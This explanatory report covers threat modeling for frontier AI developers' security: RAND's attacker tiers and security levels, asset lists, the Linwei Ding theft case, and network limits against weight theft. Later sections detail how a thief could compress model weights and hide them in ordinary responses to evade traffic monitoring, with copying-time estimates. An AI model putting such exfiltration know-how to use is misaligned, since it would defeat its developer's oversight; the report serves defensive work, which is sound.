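# Threat modeling methods for setting AI developers' security requirements

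## How a threat model becomes a security requirement

Threat modeling means working out what an organization has to protect, who might attack it and how, before deciding which defenses to pay for. Banks, software companies and nuclear plant operators all do some version of it. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of their time, are unusual in that much of what a thief would want is in a file. A trained model is, for practical purposes, its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the usage limits and monitoring that the developer applies to customers. A thief also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of under half a cent for every thousand tokens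 (word fragments) that a finished model processes.

A security requirement states what must be in place, what result the developer must achieve or what test it must pass, in terms that an outsider can check. It is based on a threat model, which describes who might attack the developer and how. Developers already build threat models in private, and RAND accepts that much of the detail has to stay private. But a stolen AI model could harm people who had no say in how well the developer guarded it. Several developers have published policies that tie their security commitments to how dangerous a model might be, and regulators may want rules of their own.

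### From asset to evidence

An *asset* is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would do harm, such as weights, code, research knowledge or training data. An *attack vector* is one technique that moves an attacker closer to the asset, such as bribing an employee or exploiting an unpatched software flaw. RAND does not count running code on a random company device with no useful permissions as a success, because it does not bring the attacker closer to the weights. An *attack path* is a sequence of vectors that together reach the asset, and a *control* is any measure that prevents, slows, detects or limits an attack.

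A *threat model* is a structured account of what an organization protects, who might attack it, how, and under which assumptions. The assumptions are easy to forget. For example, in most of its analysis of state attackers, RAND assumes that a foreign government is trying to copy weights in secret. RAND notes that a company has a significantly harder problem if its own government might openly send officers to its offices. The same defenses would protect that company less.

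Company A is an invented developer used to illustrate the terms. It stores its model's weights, which total 1 terabyte, in a single data center. Forty engineers can read the weights, and 400 researchers know the training methods. The servers that hold the weights run software from one outside supplier. Any costs or probabilities given for Company A are also invented.

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal the weights and sell them. Its easiest path is to capture an engineer's password with a fake login page, log in to a server that can read the weights, and copy the file to its own machine. Company A can stop the group from logging in by requiring a physical security key at every login, so that a password alone isn't enough.

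The group then bribes one of the forty engineers, who has a valid key. Company A responds with a second control that prevents anyone from reading the whole file until another engineer approves. The group now has to win over two engineers or go through the supplier's software, which already runs on the servers and never logs in as an engineer. Neither control applies to that software, so Company A would have to deal with it separately, perhaps by running it under an account that cannot read the weights.

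So the requirement depends heavily on which attackers and paths Company A thought of. If it had considered only stolen passwords, it would only have bought forty security keys.

It also needs evidence that the controls work. Suppose Company A gives its testers a real engineer's login and key and asks them to read a dummy file without the second approval, and all 20 of their attempts fail (invented figures). If the control let through a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 20 straight failures would be (1 − *p*)^20. That chance drops below 5% only once *p* exceeds about 14%, so the test rules out, at the usual 95% confidence, only a control that lets through more than about one attempt in seven. To rule out a rate above 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. Even then, the test would cover only one control on one path.

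### Three ways to write the requirement

The simplest way to write a security requirement is to list controls: "Company A must require physical security keys and a second approval for any full read of the weights." An auditor can check this in an afternoon. But those controls may not be enough. Company A could comply fully and still lose its weights through the supplier's software. Lists also become outdated, and their quality depends on how much their writers know about attacks. RAND says that some techniques are easier to obtain than even many security experts realize, and mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

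A requirement can instead name a result, such as "stop attackers of this tier," and leave the means to the developer. Anthropic did roughly this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 Standard, which includes security measures meant to protect model weights against non-state attackers. This kind of requirement still applies when attack techniques change, because a developer whose defenses fall behind no longer meets it. But compliance is hard to verify. Two competent reviewers can look at the same company and disagree about whether a well-funded criminal group would get in, and they may have no way to resolve the disagreement unless a break-in occurs.

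The third form is a test to pass, such as "A hired team with three months and one engineer's login must fail to copy a dummy file." This produces an observation, while the other two forms rely on an inventory or a judgment. However, the test can't cover every attack. A hired team can't actually blackmail an engineer or use techniques known only to an intelligence agency, some of which RAND expects capable states to have. A pass also applies only to the system at the time of the test, and a software update the next month may undo it.

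None of the three can replace the choice of asset and attacker. In RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say their framework addresses what an organization would probably need if it wanted to secure a given piece of research know-how against an adversary of a given capability. They decline to say which know-how deserves protection, or from whom, so someone else has to decide both before the framework yields a requirement.

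### RAND's five tiers and five levels

Threat models usually describe the attacker using RAND's five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, which rank attack operations by people, time, money and access. RAND paired each category with the security level of the same number, SL1 to SL5, defined as the protection a system needs against operations in that category.

| Tier | RAND's label | People | Time | Budget, up to | Matching level |
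|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
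| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The labels are only illustrations, so RAND's definition applies wherever it conflicts with a label. Each tier includes all the capabilities of the tiers below it. The dollar figures are the attacker's budget for one operation, and using them as a threshold that defenses must exceed requires further argument.

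RAND acknowledges that combining people, time, money and access into one number has a drawback. It is clearest at OC3, a tier that includes hackers, terrorists and disgruntled employees. One of Company A's forty engineers, acting alone with no budget, has little in common with ten professionals with $1 million, but the engineer's access puts them in the same tier. A company that reads OC3 as "organized crime" and buys defenses only against outsiders remains exposed to insiders.

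Operations in the top tier, OC5, are meant to be rare. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so a single operation at the OC5 ceiling would use more than a quarter of that amount. It would also cost more than North Korea allegedly spends on all its cyber operations in a year, which RAND puts at $400 million to $800 million. Even the richest states can run only a few of these operations at once, so a developer needs to judge whether its weights are valuable enough to be one of the targets.

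The levels combine two of the forms of requirement. Each level specifies a result, stopping a given tier of attacker, and comes with a benchmark list of controls, which RAND assigned partly from experts' scores of how feasible each attack is. A company that says "We are at SL3" can therefore mean either that it has the listed controls or that it would actually stop an OC3 operation. The second claim is much harder to support. A company also doesn't need the same level for everything it owns. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use the same five attacker tiers, give the example of a developer that aims for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its research know-how because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

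### Where developers stand

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, uses this wording and attributes the claim to two people familiar with the matter. Zougkalas (2026), writing in Greek in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, similarly puts the companies at the third level or slightly lower. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "below" level 3 in the summary but "at or below" in the text. The only named source on the point, former White House official Brianna Rosen, told the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3," which supports the lower reading.

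Whether a company is at SL3 or below it hardly matters for state attackers, since SL3 is not designed to stop OC4. It matters more for criminals and insiders, because a company at SL3 should be able to stop them and a company below it may not.

Faisal notes that Reuters could not independently verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, since an outside reviewer can miss both undisclosed controls and weaknesses. But according to Faisal, Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 puts sophisticated insiders out of scope for its current safeguards, along with state attackers who chain together new zero-days (flaws still unknown to the software's maker), and adds that no frontier developer meets that bar. The exact level is therefore in dispute, but Anthropic concedes the central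 point that these companies cannot reliably keep out a capable state.

Despite their similar names, Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 treat insiders differently. Both standards aim roughly at non-state attackers, but SL3 explicitly includes insiders, while ASL-3 excludes sophisticated ones. A developer could therefore meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3, depending on how sophisticated an insider must be before Anthropic considers the case out of scope.

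According to Mehta, Rosen says improvement would require measures such as isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and letting fewer employees see sensitive material. All of these would slow down research, which partly explains why companies that know about the gap have not closed it. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs should be required to do much more. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes developers already recruiting from the intelligence agencies, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA.

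### The public record of thefts

In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta had given the LLaMA weights to approved researchers, and someone posted them online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of its model in January 2024 and blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks began with access that the developer had granted, so requiring a security key at the developer's own login page would not have blocked either of them.

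Some attackers in 2026 gained unauthorized access to models without stealing the weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models remotely. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access had already been open for several weeks.

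In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. A break-in is not a theft of weights, but the three researchers used an AI model and were far fewer than the ten people who define OC3 in RAND's attacker tiers. RAND defined those tiers in 2024 by number of people and months of work, and both numbers are less useful for measuring an attacker's capability as software does more of the work.

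The short list of known cases is not a reliable measure of how often theft happens. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most advanced intruders stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. A state that had copied a frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it.

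## Starting from the asset: weights, code, research knowledge and training data

Asset-centric modeling starts with a list of things worth protecting, then identifies how someone could harm each one. Analysts also commonly start with an attacker, such as a criminal group with $1 million, and ask what it would try. Or they start with the software's design, map how data moves between its parts, and look for a weakness at each connection. With unlimited time, all three approaches should lead to much the same requirements. In practice, analysts are most thorough about whatever they start with. For example, someone who starts with the software will study the login page closely but may never ask what researchers tell their friends at other companies.

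### The five steps

The method has five steps: list the assets, locate every copy of each one, name the security property at stake, list the threats to that property, and derive controls from the threats. Security engineers usually work with three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read the asset, *integrity* means that only authorized people can change it, and *availability* means that they can use it when they need it.

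Naming the property helps because protecting one property can weaken another. If Company A keeps a backup of its weights in another building in case of fire, that improves availability but gives a thief a second place to steal them from.

For Company A, the steps might give the following result (the details are invented):

| Asset | Where the copies are | Property most at stake | Main threats | Resulting controls |
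|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Storage servers, memory of machines running the model, snapshots saved during training | Confidentiality | A stolen login, a bribed engineer, the supplier's software | Second approval for full reads; an account for the supplier's software that cannot read the weights |
| Code | Shared repository, engineers' laptops | Integrity, then confidentiality | A hidden change that sends out the weights; a copy of the whole repository | Review of every change by a second engineer; access only to the parts an engineer works on |
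| Research knowledge | 400 researchers' memories, documents, chat messages, slides | Confidentiality | Gossip, a rival's job offer, copied documents | Smaller project groups; alerts on unusual copying |
| Training data | Collection servers, storage, outside labelers | Integrity | Planted or altered examples | A record of where each item came from; inspection before training |

Finding all the copies is often the hardest step. Company A thinks of its weights as one file, but its training software also saves snapshots of the unfinished model, and the last few would be almost as useful to a thief as the final version. An engineer may have moved a snapshot to a test server a year ago and forgotten about it.

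The code row lists integrity first because an attacker who changes the code can use it to reach another asset. Someone who can change the program that runs the model may be able to make it send the weights to an outside machine. Company A therefore has to control changes to its code even if it would be willing to publish that code.

### Why knowledge is harder to isolate than weights

Company A can isolate its weights because it controls where the file is stored. Its researchers can query the model and study its answers without keeping a copy on their laptops, so the company can hold the weights on a few machines and concentrate its defenses there. The file's size also helps, since copying out a terabyte unnoticed takes a long time.

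Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define *algorithmic insights* as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for example by making them cheaper or more capable. The definition covers methods used before and during training, methods for improving a trained model, and methods for running it efficiently. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. The same insight may be in code on a laptop, in a design document and in the heads of researchers and executives. An employee can reveal it in conversation or by leaving it on a screen where a visitor can read it.

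A secret becomes much more likely to leak as more people know it. Suppose each person who knows Company A's training methods has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. If 40 people know them, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. With 400 people, it is 1 − 0.995^400, or about 87%.

This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalization, or giving each person only the part they need. If Company A split its methods into eight parts and gave each to a separate group of fifty people, the chance that something leaks would still be 87%. But each part would have only a 22% chance of leaking, and a single leak would reveal about an eighth of the whole. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that leaks are independent, which they would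 not be if a rival set out to hire someone from every group.

Compartments also slow research, since people in one group can't learn from another group's failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. At their two highest levels, they envisage isolated facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A developer could put its weights on a locked server without imposing these measures on most of its staff.

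The two assets also overlap, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat adequate protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting the insights. Guarding the insights more heavily than the weights would make little sense if a thief could recover the techniques from the weights.

It isn't obvious which asset a thief should prefer. Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. But that person can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that pace, stealing a technique that halves the computing power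 needed for training would be equivalent to gaining about eight months of the field's algorithmic progress.

### Six properties of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. Four of them affect how easily an insight leaks:

- *Complexity and size.* A researcher can remember a trick that takes a few lines of pseudocode. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry away.
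- *Access.* An insight becomes more exposed as more employees and contractors need it for their work.
- *Medium and location.* A thief needs different methods to get at a document, a code repository and a person's memory.
- *Observability.* Outsiders can sometimes infer a technique from how the product behaves. They could see that reasoning models existed, for instance, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

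The other two properties affect how much anyone would want the insight. *Transferability* is how well it carries over to other models, hardware and tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it stays valuable until a better technique replaces it or someone else discovers it independently, which can take from weeks to years.

These properties can rule out some spending. If competitors will discover a technique on their own in two months, Company A gains little from a vetting program that takes a year to set up. If customers can infer the technique by using the product, tighter control of documents will not keep it secret for long. However, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak through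 an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a complete set of protections for each level of attacker, rather than a table that matches each type of insight to its controls, because a single insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe can be code, an internal document and something its developers know, so a thief could copy the repository, steal the document or get a developer to talk. A table that classed the recipe as "code" would lead the company to defend the repository and neglect the document and the developers.

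That is a fair criticism of Company A's table, which has one row for research knowledge and two controls for all 400 people and their documents. The company could give each form of research knowledge its own row. This would make the table more accurate but much longer, and at some point it would be cheaper to protect the whole research organization to one standard, as RAND proposes.

### Why training data raises tampering as much as theft

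An attacker who steals Company A's training data saves the cost of collecting and cleaning it, and one who alters the data can change how the model behaves for every customer. Company A may not notice the change, because the model learns its behavior from the data instead of following written rules that a programmer could check.

Tampering can also require very little access. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) divides confidentiality into four degrees of reading and integrity into four degrees of writing. With availability, that makes nine capabilities an attacker might have over an asset. The weakest form of writing, "contribute," means adding data without being able to read the rest.

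In one of their examples, a dataset combines two sources, and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker can't see the other source and can make only changes subtle enough to pass a manual inspection. The attacker can therefore only contribute to the combined dataset, but that can be enough to poison the training and so influence the finished model. For Company A, the attacker might edit web pages that the company is going to collect, without ever accessing its network.

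Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training normally only has to read the dataset, so a developer can deny the training programs permission to change it. Company A can also record a digital fingerprint of each file after inspection and check that it still matches before training. Both measures protect data after it arrives, but they don't help if a page was already poisoned when Company A collected it, so the company also needs to control which sources it accepts and how it inspects the data.

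### The case for modeling AI by asset

The three Intel researchers developed these capabilities as part of a broader argument for starting with assets. They criticize what they call top-down analysis, in which a defender takes a known attack and checks whether each of its steps would work against the product. Defenders can find such attacks in ATLAS, a framework from the American nonprofit MITRE that describes the steps of attacks on AI systems. Top-down analysis requires the defender to examine the product again for every attack and to understand every system the attack might pass through.

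Suppose Company A has 20 separate systems and wants to consider 50 known attacks (invented figures). If it checks each system against each attack, it may need 1,000 checks, and each newly published attack adds up to 20 more. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues propose studying each system once and recording what each flaw would let an attacker do to which asset. When a new attack appears, the company looks up whether any recorded flaw provides the capabilities the attack needs.

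They take a similar approach to products whose inner workings the defender cannot see. Company A can't inspect its supplier's code, but it can write down an assumption, such as "this software can read everything on the server," and justify it. If the assumption turns out wrong, the company knows which conclusions to revisit.

The approach saves work only when the record is good. A new attack sometimes reveals a flaw in a component that everyone thought was harmless, and then the company has to go back and study that component again. The list of assets is also narrower than a frontier developer needs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues name eight types:

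- inputs
- outputs
- details that explain outputs
- datasets
- model parameters
- criteria for validation and monitoring
- results of validation and monitoring
- hyperparameters, which are settings such as the model's architecture and learning rate

Hyperparameters cover part of a training recipe, but none of the eight types covers source code or researchers' knowledge, so Company A would have to add both.

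### NIST's map of an AI data center

A map of the data center can help with the step of locating copies. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, provide one in a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published it in July 2026 for public comment. They adapt NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and divide an AI data center into four zones:

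- The *computing zone* trains and runs models.
- The *data storage zone* holds datasets and models.
- The *access zone* connects the center to users and outside networks.
- The *management zone* lets administrators configure and monitor the rest.

Company A's weights are exposed in all four zones. The file is in storage, and a working copy is in the memory of the chips that run the model. In the access zone, an attacker can send the model huge numbers of questions and train an imitation on the answers. This is called a distillation attack, and it may give the attacker much of the file's value without the file itself. The management zone connects to a small controller on each server's motherboard, which administrators use to restart and repair the machine remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system, and Guo and Tomlinson report known flaws in such controllers that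 allow full remote access. Company A's security keys and second approvals would not stop an attacker who got in through the controller.

Guo and Tomlinson mainly ask where protections designed for supercomputers fall short in AI data centers. The clearest gap is in the access zone, because an AI data center answers requests from the public and may exchange data with outside systems, which exposes it to more attackers. Customers may share chips, and if the operator doesn't clear a chip's memory properly, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. They also count AI agents as potential insiders, since an agent can act on its own with the access it is given. They find no established standards or best practices written specifically for AI data centers.

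The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson list insiders and suppliers among the threats, but they leave personnel, the supply chain, the building and its perimeter to a companion effort. A developer could therefore follow guidelines based on this map and still have little protection for what its researchers know. The map covers most of Company A's first and last rows, but very little of its third.

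### The Linwei Ding case

The method can be tested against a publicly documented theft at Google. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centers. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that from May 2022 to May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account. He allegedly copied text from the original files into the Notes application on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded those.

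According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that Ding had stolen trade secrets about Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of these secrets concerned model weights. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and reduce its reliance on Nvidia.

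In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found that proof insufficient and threw out the espionage counts, but let the theft convictions stand. One of the judge's reasons, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), was that nothing indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day. Ding is appealing the conviction.

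A threat model centered on weights would almost certainly have missed this theft. Controls on the servers that hold weights don't apply to someone reading design documents on a laptop. An alarm for large transfers would not have helped much either. Fox Business' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* reports a total of roughly 14,000 pages. Even at 1 megabyte per page, that is 14 gigabytes, or 1.4% of the size of Company A's weights, spread over almost a year.

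Company A's list of four assets would have covered the theft only somewhat better. The stolen software designs fit under code or research knowledge, but chip designs do not clearly fit under any of the four. To cover them, the company would have had to ask more broadly what a competitor would pay for.

But a better list would not have been enough, because Google evidently knew that these documents were valuable. According to the indictment, it restricted them to employees whose jobs required them, including Ding, and logged file transfers to outside storage services. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement claiming to have deleted everything. At the end of that month, after learning that Ding had presented a startup to investors in Beijing, Google searched the network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before.

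Google had identified the asset and recorded the evidence, but it lacked a control that caught an authorized reader copying text into another format. Company A could address this gap with a requirement that sets a time limit: "The company must detect the upload of confidential text to a personal account within seven days, even if the employee has changed the file format." Its testers could check this with dummy documents, copying them through a notes application as Ding did.

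The case also shows an advantage of starting from the asset. Even with the evidence from a trial, prosecutors and the judge disagreed about whether Ding meant to help a government. A security team that had to decide first whether it was facing a state or an ambitious employee would have far less evidence. Google lost the same documents whatever Ding's motive, and The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that the ruling does not exonerate the company's security.

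### What an asset list can miss

Critics can object that an asset list identifies what is worth stealing but gives little information about how someone would reach it. The supplier's software appears in Company A's table only because the company already knew it was a threat. The software isn't one of the four assets, so nothing in the first step would have prompted an analyst to look at it.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their method records what each flaw allows and which assets depend on which others, so an analyst can trace a change in the training data through to the finished model. They also regard attack-first frameworks as a complement to their own, which seems right. An asset list helps Company A decide what an attack path could lead to, but it is a poor way to find the path, because a record of capabilities doesn't show the order in which an attacker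 would use them, how long the attack would take or where the company could interrupt it.

The other objection is that a list of assets can leave out copies. If Company A protects three known copies of its weights perfectly but forgets one on a test server, a thief can steal that one instead. The company can scan its machines for files that match the weights, but a simple match will miss a copy that an engineer has compressed or trained further.

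Company A can at least estimate how many copies it has not found. Ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 12 copies and the other finds 10, with 8 in common (invented figures). The second team found 8 of the first team's 12, or two-thirds, so its 10 copies are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so there is probably about one copy left to find.

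The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every copy is equally easy to find. If both teams rely on the same inventory software, they will both miss whatever it can't detect, such as a drive in someone's desk, and the estimate will be too low. Company A would do better to have one team scan the network while the other interviews engineers about where they have stored copies.

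## Model size and limits on outbound data

A terabyte takes a long time to send over a slow connection, and Company A can choose how slow the connection is. This lets it calculate a security requirement from a single property of the asset. The time a thief needs to copy the weights over a network is

*T* = *S* / *R*

where *S* is the size of the file and *R* is the rate at which data can leave the servers. At 1 megabyte per second, Company A's 1 terabyte takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. If the company wants a copy to take a year, it has to divide a terabyte by the 31.5 million seconds in a year, which gives a cap of about 32 kilobytes per second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day.

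Company A could then write: "Hardware at the boundary must hold all outbound data from the weight servers to 32 kilobytes per second." A tester can check this by trying to send data faster. The cap also works however the thief got in. A bribed engineer and the supplier's software would both have to send the file through the same connection, while the second approval for full reads stopped only the engineer.

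*Activating ASL3 Protections* describes the preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, along with systems that can block traffic when unusual volumes suggest that someone is copying model weights. The company expected to reach limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish copying before anyone noticed. The announcement gives no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long copying would take.

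### What a working model has to send

The cap also applies to everything the model writes for customers. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 2.7 gigabytes a day is enough for about 91,000 users, or fewer than 1,800 if each also receives one image a day.

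If a thief can first compress the weights tenfold, Company A has to lower the cap to about 3 kilobytes per second to keep the copying time at a year. It could then serve only about 9,000 text users.

The largest services send far more than this. A 2026 post, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 terabyte. A cap just high enough for that traffic would let a thief send out the weights in about a day. One reader of the post estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both the daily output of a single data center and the size of the weights, which leaves the ratio between them much the same.

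Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Greenblatt reasoned that a developer would be unlikely to run its best model on vastly more text than it used in training, because it would do better to spend more on training instead. The model's lifetime output would then be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. In the best case, the output would be smaller than the weights, and the developer could set a lifetime limit on outbound data that made theft over the network impossible. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building instead, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

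A terabyte a day adds up to 365 times the size of Company A's weights over a year. That ratio is within Greenblatt's range, but it rules out the best case for a mass-market product. The best case is more plausible for a model that only the developer's own researchers use, especially if they work inside the boundary.

Developers can also compress the text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) put copies of a small, less sensitive model on both sides of the boundary. The small model can predict much of what the large one writes, so the servers only need to send the parts it would get wrong. With versions of the small model trained for particular topics, this method reduced chatbot text to about 9% of its original size, measured in tokens of fixed length. Some math answers fell below 4% when the large model was asked for a shorter answer before compression.

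Even a tenfold reduction would let Company A serve about 910,000 text users under the original cap, but a thief who compressed the weights tenfold would cancel that gain.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method, in which the small model drafts an answer and asks the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected servers. On three hard benchmarks, the small model then solved 7% to 38% of the problems that it had failed but the large model had solved. However, the large model had access to the correct answers when it replied. When the small model answered its own questions, it still solved 6.5% to 36%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from checking its own work, and the method is far from able to replace ordinary output.

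### How far a thief can shrink the weights

Brown and colleagues study a thief who has already broken into a server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The thief has no physical access and must send the weights out over the network. Because the developer inspects outgoing traffic, the thief hides them in the model's normal responses to accounts the thief controls. The study doesn't cover how the thief gets into the server, which may be the hardest part.

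They calculate copying time as

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

As before, the formula divides the amount of data to be stolen by the amount the thief can take per day. *M* is the size of the model, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the data each user receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each response that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, they assume 3.6 terabytes of weights, 32-fold compression, up to 200,000 accounts and a hidden share of up to 10%. They also assume a 0.1% chance each day that the developer notices the theft, so a theft that takes *T* days finishes unnoticed with probability 0.999^*T*.

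With the maximum number of accounts and the maximum hidden share, the formula gives these results:

| What users receive | Copying time, uncompressed | Copying time, compressed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, uncompressed | Chance of finishing unnoticed, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 0.2% | 83% |
| Text and images | 118 days | 3.7 days | 89% | 99.6% |
| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours | 99.4% | 99.98% |

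Brown and colleagues write that compression cuts the time required from months to days, which fits the service with images. For text alone, it cuts the time from 16 years to about six months.

The thief's chance of success depends heavily on the assumed 0.1% daily chance that the developer notices. If that daily chance were 1%, the thief's chance of finishing the 188-day copy would fall from 83% to 15%. The formula also keeps the daily chance the same however much the thief sends, which seems to favor a thief operating 200,000 fake accounts. It leaves out the computation needed to compress the weights on the developer's servers, which the developer might notice.

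The 32-fold figure is also an extrapolation. In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the compressed weights needed further training before they worked well again. By the researchers' count, 16-fold compression then lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by only 1.6 points. At about 28-fold, the score fell from 56.5 to 48.4 (guessing gives about 25). The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 at only about 11-fold, but that model received a twentieth as much further training. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models compress better. They found that the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold, but they did not test whether that model still worked.

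Nobody outside the labs knows the figure for a current frontier model. But Company A should set *S* to the size of the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing, not the size of the file on its disk. If that copy is 1/32 of a terabyte, the company must cap outbound data at 1 kilobyte per second for copying to take a year. That is enough bandwidth for fewer than 3,000 text users.

Brown and colleagues tested three defenses that change the weights themselves:

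- *Making the weights harder to compress.* Extra training raised the cost of compression by 3% to 10%. For Company A, that would add between 11 and 37 days to a one-year copy.
- *Rearranging the weights at intervals.* The model behaves the same, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. The researchers found a way for a thief to undo much of this.
- *Hiding a signature in the weights.* If a stolen copy turns up, the signature identifies when and where it was taken. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training, but the researchers did not test it against a thief trying to remove it.

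They favor the signature because it is cheap and works. But it doesn't slow the copying, and it helps only if the developer can examine the stolen weights, which a government using them in secret would not allow.

They also recommend strict upload limits and separating the language model from the systems that produce images and voice. If Company A's servers with the weights sent only text to a separate image system, a thief would need 188 days to steal the weights instead of 3.7, as the first row of the table shows.

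### Checking the model's answers

Reducing the share of traffic that can carry stolen data also lengthens the copying time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by regenerating some of the model's answers on a separate, trusted server.

A language model picks each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. If the developer records the seed, the trusted server can repeat the calculation and should get almost exactly the same tokens. Because of small rounding differences between machines, more than one token could plausibly result at about 2% of positions. A thief who hides data by changing the answer has to keep to those plausible tokens or risk detection.

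On a model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers found that this reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic, which would make copying more than 200 times slower. If a 1-terabyte model sends out a terabyte a day, copying it would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

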